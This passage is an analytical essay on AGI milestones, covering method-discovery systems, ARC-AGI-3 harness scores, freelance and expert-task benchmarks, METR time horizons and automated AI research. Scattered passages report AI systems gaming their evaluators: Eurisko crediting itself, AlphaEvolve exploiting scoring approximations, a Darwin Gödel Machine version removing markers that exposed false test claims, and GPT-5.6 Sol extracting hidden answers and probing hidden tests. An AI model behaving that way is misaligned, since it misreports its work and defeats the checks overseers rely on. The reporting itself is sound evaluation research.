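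Failure to rediscover a breakthrough would mean more if there were a good reason to expect it from every model of a given kind. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models lack a way to invent new explanatory hypotheses. *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, an article in The Decoder, reports his argument that a model learns from the error between its predictions and the data, and that Einstein had almost no such error to learn from. Newton's theory fitted nearly everything except Mercury's orbit, an anomaly astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached his starting principles by imagining physical sensations, such as falling freely.

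This overlooks a conflict that could be noticed without new data. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Both statements were in print by 1911, and a system without a body could compare them. But Abraham and Nordström found that noticing the conflict was not enough to resolve it.

Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. Test organisers could therefore learn more than a single pass or fail would show by supplying Einstein's clues one at a time, starting with the conflict over instant gravity, and recording how many a system needs before it reaches the equations. If Zahavy is right, even much stronger models would keep needing the same principles. With a less famous discovery, students who had not yet studied the subject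 could also take the test, and their results would show how many clues a capable person needs.

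## Systems that devise their own methods

Most claims that a system has devised its own method are open to question, because people usually lay out part of the method beforehand. For example, a language model that derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions would be carrying out a method that a person had started.

People vary in how much they spell out when they give an AI system a task. If a delivery company asks for help because its service is "a mess", the system could respond with more or less independence.

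| Degree | What the system does | For the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Picks one of several given methods | It chooses the best of ten route-planning programs |
| Tuning | Adjusts the settings of a given method | It changes how heavily the program weighs traffic |
| Searching | Tries many methods from a space that people laid out, guided by a score | It writes thousands of planning programs and keeps those with the shortest routes |
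| Re-representing | Finds a new description that makes the problem easier | It plans by neighbourhood instead of by parcel, so a few dozen choices replace thousands |
| Formulating | Turns a vague problem into a solvable one, with its own test of success | It finds that customers mind missed time slots more than slow routes, and measures those |

An older proposal, the Lovelace Test of 2001, is pass/fail. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a system passes if it originates something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This is too easy for a large neural network, because its designers cannot trace most of its outputs, good or bad, to anything they built in. It is more useful to ask what people contributed to the result.

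### Anthropogenic debt

Roitblat calls the parts of a solution that people supplied "anthropogenic debt". He argues that a generally intelligent system would have to create its own representations and ways of evaluating them, which in the terms above means re-representing and formulating. Selecting, tuning and searching start from what Herbert Simon called a well-structured problem, one that comes with a test for solutions, a set of possible states and a set of allowed moves. Roitblat compares a system that solves such a problem to a marathon runner who drives to within a few feet of the finish and walks across.

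His main example is a set of 100 visual puzzles that Mikhail Bongard published in a book on computer vision. Each puzzle shows six drawings on the left and six on the right. The solver must name a feature that all the drawings on the left share and none on the right has. The feature can be any visual relation, so nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

In 2018 a developer named Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images built from 24 basic drawing units, such as circles and quadrangles. It then did passably well on a changed version of these puzzles, in which it saw five drawings from each side and chose which of two further drawings belonged on the left. Random guessing would get half of these questions right, but it could not produce the description in words that the original puzzles require. Kharagorgiev said that he had solved the puzzles only in a simplified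 form. Roitblat credits him, rather than his network, with most of the intelligence.

The mutilated checkerboard shows how changing the representation of a problem can make it easier. Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a checkerboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could try every arrangement, but even the full board can be covered in over 12 million ways. Another approach is to count colours. Each domino covers one black and one red square, but the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement works. The same argument applies to a board of a million squares, where trying every arrangement is hopeless.

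Roitblat also lists 17 things that people contribute to language models, from the training data and the number of layers to the prompt. He lists only one contribution from the machine, adjusting parameters. But this mixes the help people give in building a system with the help they give in solving a particular problem. A woman who solves a Bongard puzzle relies on eyes that evolved and on what her teachers taught her, yet nobody gives her less credit for that. A model that looked at all twelve drawings and named the feature would likewise depend on people for its training, but not for the simplification that Kharagorgiev supplied.

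The prompt is an easily overlooked example of the second kind of debt. Roitblat cites a 2024 study that compared doctors with a language model working "standalone". The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while the doctors who used the model wrote their own in a few minutes.

### AM and Eurisko

AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the 1970s, was an early example of how a system's discoveries can depend on human work that is easy to overlook. It started with about 115 simple concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and judging how interesting they were. It worked on the most interesting tasks first and arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes. It also came across Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

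Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna examined Lenat's account in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984). They found that he described a few general rules at work, but the details he gave of the program showed that it relied on a lot of special-purpose code. They paid particular attention to the step from collections of objects to numbers. If Lenat had written a rule that suited only that step, he deserves part of the credit for the discovery of numbers.

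Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation the same year, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by editing the old ones. Its definition of equal lists was roughly

equal(x, y): the first items are equal, and the rest of x equals the rest of y

If AM deletes the condition about the first items, two lists count as equal whenever they have the same length, which leads easily to the idea of a number. One random deletion produced an important concept because Lisp is so close to the mathematics that AM was exploring. As the concepts became more complicated, their definitions grew longer, and random edits were less likely to produce anything meaningful.

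The same problem stopped AM from improving its own rules of thumb, which were long pieces of code. For its successor, Eurisko, Lenat broke the rules into many small parts so that single changes would again make sense. In 1981 he entered Eurisko's designs in a national tournament of a science-fiction war game in which players build fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Eurisko's fleet had a large number of slow, heavily armed ships, and Lenat won. He won again the next year under changed rules. Each morning he had looked through the program's results and removed the bad ideas. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 per cent, an estimate of a kind that few developers have offered since.

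### How FunSearch found its functions

FunSearch replaces random edits with suggestions from a language model, which tends to propose sensible changes because it was trained on a great deal of human code. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to cap sets in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line, counting lines that wrap around at the edges. In the card game Set, where each card has four features with three possible values each, a cap set is a group of cards that contains no valid set. The largest such group has 20 cards.

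People supply FunSearch with two programs. One scores each candidate, in this case by the size of the cap set it produces. The other, called the skeleton, builds a cap set by adding points in order of priority and skipping any that would complete a line. The skeleton lacks only the function that assigns the priorities, which FunSearch evolves. The first version of this function gives every point the same priority.

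The system then repeatedly shows the language model two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, and has it write the next version. The evaluator runs each new function and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or builds an invalid set. The remaining functions go into a database of "islands", which evolve independently so that one mediocre idea cannot spread to all of them. Every four hours FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

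Within an island, FunSearch groups functions that have identical scores and picks group i with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a setting called temperature. When T is 1, a group that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely to supply the next example. When T is 0.5, it is 7.4 times as likely. A high temperature therefore keeps weaker ideas in play, and a low one concentrates on the best.

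FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions after about a million samples, where the best known had 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. At that rate, ten runs would have about a one in four chance of finding one, so a single failed run is weak evidence against the method.

A related result shows how people and the program shared the work. FunSearch raised the best known lower limit on the growth rate of the largest cap sets, as the dimension increases, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning function and noticed that it treated four groups of three coordinates symmetrically. When they restricted the search to symmetrical solutions, the limit rose to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came after people recognised the symmetry in the function's code, and FunSearch could not have decided by itself to search for it.

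FunSearch also produced a method for packing items of various sizes into as few bins as possible as they arrive. The usual rule puts each item in the fullest bin where it still fits. FunSearch's rule does so only if the fit is very tight and otherwise picks a bin that leaves more room, which avoids small gaps that nothing will fill. On one set of 100,000 items, the usual rule used 3.79 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more. This result would have met the milestone "AI devises a useful new method" in 2023, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the language model as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas" and little grasp of the problem.

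### AlphaEvolve and expert advice

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, can rewrite whole files of code and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. The researchers mostly had it evolve programs that search for a solution, so that one call to the language model could start a search through millions of candidates with little computation.

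FunSearch gained nothing from a larger language model, which suggests that its results came mostly from the search. AlphaEvolve does better with a larger model, so the model's own knowledge contributes more than it did in FunSearch. With a cheap model, AlphaEvolve beat the published record on an easy problem for a few dollars, but it could not find the most elaborate constructions on a harder one.

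Expert advice also contributes to these systems' results. In one problem, the goal is to find the smallest Nikodym set in a grid of q × q points, which means leaving out as many points as possible while keeping a certain property. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that mathematicians could leave out about q^1.5, without saying how. It immediately did much better and eventually matched that result. For q near 10,000, this is roughly a million points instead of 90,000. Roitblat counts the items that people supplied, but this doesn't measure how much a single sentence of advice can help.

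Setting up one of these problems usually took a few hours at most, but formulating a problem can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, describes subject experts spending many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions. Most of the 67 problems were easier to formulate because Georgiev and colleagues could restate them as a search for the best bound on some number.

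Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They were impressed that in four dimensions it produced nearly the same construction as an earlier paper they had not given it. But the language model may have been trained on that paper, so this result is weaker evidence than the new constructions.

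*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four similar open systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming, with 100 steps in each run. The most common edit was changing a number in an existing program. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise its score. About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. In the mathematical tasks, the winning program was typically only six generations from the starting one, so most of each run was spent on branches that did not lead to the winning program.

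Some of the gains came from overfitting to the public tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programming solutions on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, one system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved.

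*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the advantage does not depend on a secret model or a huge budget. Anyone who can write a good scoring program can now have a machine search for methods, which is progress for the field even if each search is narrow.

### Discovered learning rules and self-modifying agents

People also invented the methods by which machines learn, so a system that devised a better one might improve at everything it learns. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to find learning methods almost from scratch. Each candidate method had three initially empty functions, for setting up, predicting and learning. An evolutionary search, which used no language model, filled them with basic mathematical operations such as multiplying two vectors. The search rediscovered a two-layer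 neural network trained by backpropagation, which adjusts each parameter in proportion to its share of the error. On a simplified image task, the best evolved method reached about 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 for a similar network designed by hand.

That result challenges Roitblat's claim that no step-by-step procedure can solve insight problems in general, because a blind search found backpropagation, which he gives as an example of human insight. The search had an easier job than the original inventors, since people had chosen the operations and the practice tasks and knew that a solution existed. Even so, machines may not need insight to arrive at inventions that people needed insight to make. Re-representing is therefore another milestone that a narrow system can sometimes reach.

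*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, Nature, 2025) went further. In reinforcement learning, people normally write the rule that turns experience and rewards into better behaviour. In this study, a separate neural network supplied the rule. Many learners used it to play different games, and the researchers adjusted the network to make them learn better. The learners also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and training determined how the rule used them. These predictions turned out to carry information about upcoming rewards and changes in behaviour.

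The resulting rule beat every published human-designed rule on 57 Atari games, with a typical score nearly 14 times the human level. It also did well on games not used to discover it, and a version discovered on 103 environments instead of 57 was more widely useful. This comes closer to re-representing than AlphaEvolve's usual work does, because the learners determined for themselves what to predict. But people still have to define the rewards the rule learns from.

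*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and tests software. The agent edits its own code, and each new version is tested on a benchmark to see whether it is better. An archive keeps the working versions, including mediocre ones that might lead to better ones later. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second benchmark. The agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and began to generate several solutions and choose between them. It did not change its underlying language model or the procedure that selected versions from the archive. EvoX, one of the systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, does change its search strategy during a run.

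| System | What people supplied | What the system devised | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Lisp, starting concepts, rules of thumb | New mathematical concepts | Searching |
| Eurisko | The rules of the game, daily weeding | Fleets and rules of thumb | Searching |
| FunSearch | A score and a skeleton | One function in a program | Searching |
| AlphaEvolve | A score, a starting program, often expert advice | Programs that search | Searching |
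| AutoML-Zero | Basic operations and practice tasks | A learning method | Searching |
| Oh and colleagues' system | Games, rewards, the form of the rule | A learning rule and what to predict | Searching, with some re-representing |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model, a benchmark, a selection procedure | Its own tools and workflow | Searching |

None of these systems formulated its own problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a better possible example of re-representing a problem than their work does, because it uses a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated differentiation. However, Alpöge chose the setting, and the public account does not show who first thought of the substitution.

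All these systems improve whatever their evaluators measure, even when people wanted something else. One of Eurisko's rules raised its own rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers of other successful rules. Georgiev and colleagues caught AlphaEvolve exploiting approximations in their scoring programs. When the Darwin Gödel Machine had to stop a language model from falsely claiming to have run tests, one version removed the markers that revealed the false claims. A system that formulated its own problem would have to recognize that such a solution doesn't achieve the intended goal, which none of these evaluators could do.

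### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Systems tested on ARC-AGI-3 must work out the goal as well as the method. The benchmark continues the series that began with Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he based on his view of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of operations that people had written by hand.

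Contamination later became a problem. While solving a puzzle from the series, Google's Gemini 3 used the standard code for the puzzle's colours, such as 6 for magenta, although its instructions didn't mention the code. The foundation concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games played on a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation uses half of the private games to test commercial models.

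A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the system's number of actions and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. A cap prevents a lucky shortcut from counting for much, and later levels carry more weight. Thinking time does not affect the score, even if a system considers a move for an hour.

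The claim that people can solve all the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, which was the foundation's condition for keeping it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, so a perfect score is well above what a typical person achieves.

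When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in one harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions) and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the second harness, at maximum effort, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The organisers had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than models.

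In its notes, Astra wrote itself a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and for moving guards. Nobody had given it these descriptions, so this is re-representing on a small scale, in worlds that people designed to be understandable within minutes.

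### Whose score is 99.9 per cent?

The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

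| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The article also corrects TNW's launch report, which had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, as if both had used the same harness.

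If the adapter contained a strategy for the games, the second score would largely reflect its designers' work. For example, researchers built a harness around a few of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without the harness. The foundation has also published a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves.

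The adapter's results, by contrast, are above 96 per cent at every effort level across 55 private games, and its features are meant for long conversations of any kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet makes the same distinction, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings available to all customers, as long as testers report them and their cost. On this view, Astra worked out the games using a method that OpenAI's engineers devised for remembering what it had learned.

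In July, OpenAI had argued for judging a model with its tools. In the harness used at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and could not see its earliest moves once the history grew too long. With both problems fixed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. Human players do not have to work out the game afresh before each move. OpenAI also trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and sells them that way, so a test without it does not measure the product people use.

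That reply is convincing if the question is what the whole system can do, as it is under most definitions of AGI. ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should also manage under the standard conditions, because they provide all the information needed and leave the model to decide what to keep. Deciding what to write down is part of devising a method, and Astra is clearly worse at it than at playing. Astra also scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, which would be odd if the standard harness mainly measured reasoning. The two scores are best read together, because the gap between them estimates how much Astra still depends on memory designed by people.

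People may have helped through training as well as through the harness. Companies could have trained their newer models on similar games once the format became public in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent in July. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type, though it cannot show what Anthropic did. No Witness result for Astra appears to have been published, though one would help to show how far its skill extends.

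ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Players must discover the goal, which is harder than being told it, but they can assume that a designer set one. In the first example, there may be no definite goal to discover, because the delivery company may not know what it wants until someone proposes a way to measure it.

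## Doing paid work and AI research

The main argument for basing milestones on paid work instead of games or exams is that a client, such as a delivery company, can refuse to pay for work that doesn't help, even if it can't say what it wants. Clients also bring problems that no test designer thought of, and a client who loses money has a reason to look for tricks. Steve Newman, who warned against proxy tasks, writes in *Beyond the Turing Test* that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job".

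But people discover a trick only if they look for it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a freelance project that called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A client who only glanced at the picture might have paid for the work.

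### The employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which calls for general systems that can learn paid work as a new employee does, rather than a separate machine for each job. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, ranks this test as more demanding than earning a university degree. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, programmer and roofer's helper, and probably no narrow system could learn all six.

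Nobody runs the test in this form, and counting jobs lost to automation is a poor substitute. Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd challenge, points out that a new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what the worker did. Automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators but could not greet a caller or take a message.

Machines could also be capable of most jobs long before employment figures showed it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy, because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first.

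### A million, a billion and a hundred billion dollars

Profit is easier to count. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to work out what sells, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price and run the marketing, with a person approving a few of the steps.

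Without the restriction to retail, an agent could often pass by luck. An agent that stakes the whole $100,000 on a single fair bet can have a one in ten chance of ending up with $1 million, and no strategy in a fair game can do better. Even if every general system passed, a single pass would then be only ten times as likely from a general system as from a gambler, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. Requiring three passes in a row, each with a new stake, would cut the gambler's chance to one in a thousand. The restriction to retail makes pure luck less likely to work, but a script that copies best-selling phone cases and lists them by the thousand could still pass.

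R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. He defined it as an agent that creates a viral app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. That concession undermines the definition, because an app can succeed by luck, while a company like Nvidia has to keep designing better chips for decades. If 100,000 agents each launch an app with a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a hit, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will succeed.

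The largest sum comes from a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profit due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms, which require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft also kept its rights to the models until 2032, including any developed after AGI.

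The panel was an improvement, because profit is a very poor measure of generality. Apple earned almost $100 billion in its 2022 financial year, and about half its sales came from the iPhone. According to R&D World, Gary Marcus's favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which he calls "about as specialized as you can get", though many biologists use it every day. A general system could also fall short of $100 billion if competitors drove the price of its work down to the cost of running it.

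### Freelance projects and expert tasks

Researchers can measure AI's work directly, without waiting for anyone to buy it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork. They include 3D models, architecture, video, music and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the averages were 29 hours and $633.

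An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and submits a finished product. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators vote on each project and agree about 94 per cent of the time.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5 per cent). Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in July 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, quoted its score as 16.1 per cent, from the first version of the results. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 41 per cent.

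Better models account for only part of the improvement. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Customers can buy such help too, so the new set-up is fair, but it makes the rise a poor measure of how much the models improved.

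Fable 5's score also shows why a company might not hire it. The July tests allowed it up to $150 per project. If it had used the whole budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, around 50% more than the average human price. The client would also have had to check about six products to find the acceptable one. An agent that can do a sixth of the work can therefore still take almost none of it, unless it can tell in advance which jobs it will do well.

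OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from occupations instead of past sales. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation or an insurance report. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts compared work by people and models without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

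The work itself contained other clues to who had done it. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, and xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. Gizmodo reported 38.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 12.4 per cent for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI designed and ran the test, although a competitor's model led the first results it published.

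When ties count as successes, a model as good as the experts would score slightly above 50 per cent, the mark people often treat as equality. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74 per cent, for example, consisted of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. With the same share of ties, two equally good workers would each score 57 per cent.

Both benchmarks use human judges because automatic ones are unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its verdicts on earlier models matched those of people. The AI judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 per cent, while people had put it at 6.3 per cent. It could rank the models, but it could not operate 3D software well enough to catch a fake render.

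### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Its tasks are mostly in software, and METR estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The formula comes from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.7 will complete about 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. The horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long a model can work on its own, and a model may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

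The choice of tasks affects the estimated time horizon. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (about sevenfold growth a year), compared with every 165 days on the old tasks (less than fivefold).

The last time horizon comfortably within the range of METR's tasks was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR put the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks are long enough.

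Cheating has made the problem worse. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR caught the model extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer, and slipping exploits into its submissions to learn about hidden tests. Its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% range |
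|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at the recent rate. This measure can't show whether the trend continued after February.

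### Why the measures disagree

GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts in 84.9 per cent of GDPval comparisons, but satisfied clients on only 6.3 per cent of freelance projects. The time horizon also predicts the freelance results poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so if the horizon applied to freelance work, it should have completed roughly half of the projects of median length, but it completed only 4 per cent of the whole set.

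Length probably doesn't explain the gap with GDPval, even though the freelance projects take about four times as long. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on them doesn't fall as the human time rises. Models still fail to transcribe music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours.

The kind of work explains more of the difference in results. Mazeika and colleagues needed products that evaluators could inspect on screen or listen to, which favoured projects in design, video and music. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, which suit a system trained on text. METR's tasks have clear tests of success, and developers can train systems on many similar tasks.

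The clients in both work benchmarks are also unusually helpful, because they state everything they want at the start, supply the right files and never change their minds. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they got less context. Scale Labs says the Remote Labor Index excludes work such as customer service, tutoring, physical labour and projects whose results take months to appear. These exclusions cover the jobs of cleaner, roofer's helper and probably receptionist on Nilsson's list. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions. They expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

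*Agents' Last Exam*, a newer benchmark of long professional tasks, suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 still fail at much of this work. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest, passing 45.9 per cent of 122 tasks in 55 industries, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 per cent. That four-task difference is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

### Why AI research gets so much attention

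If machines learn to do AI research, they could learn all other occupations faster. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation building a more capable one. In *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast published in 2025, AI systems do most, and later all, of the research that takes AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year.

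In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

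The speed-up depends on how much of the work machines take over. If they do a share f of it s times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

Machines that did half of the work instantly would only double the pace of research. One of the 25 people interviewed named a tenfold rise in researchers' productivity as a milestone, which would require machines to do at least 90 per cent of the work. This calculation leaves out the supply of computing power for running experiments, which 11 of the 25 mentioned as a possible limit.

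### The milestones that researchers named

Field and colleagues asked what would change the researchers' minds. Most of the answers have a weakness that is familiar from other milestones.

| Milestone | Why reaching it could mislead |
|---|---|
| A model writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | A computer may be able to check that kind of code automatically |
| A model reaches a 40-hour time horizon | The result depends on the tasks and on the treatment of cheating |
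| A model trains a 7-billion-parameter model on its own | It may be following a published recipe |
| A model proposes a new training method and shows that it works at a scale of 30 billion parameters | One success may come from many failed attempts |
| Researchers become ten times as productive | They may misjudge how much the AI helps |
| Models judge research ideas well in fields they were not trained on | Nobody may know for years which ideas were good |
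| Models become less uneven across subjects | Their weakest subjects may be missing from the tests |
| Companies keep their most capable models for internal use | They may do so because of cost or safety |

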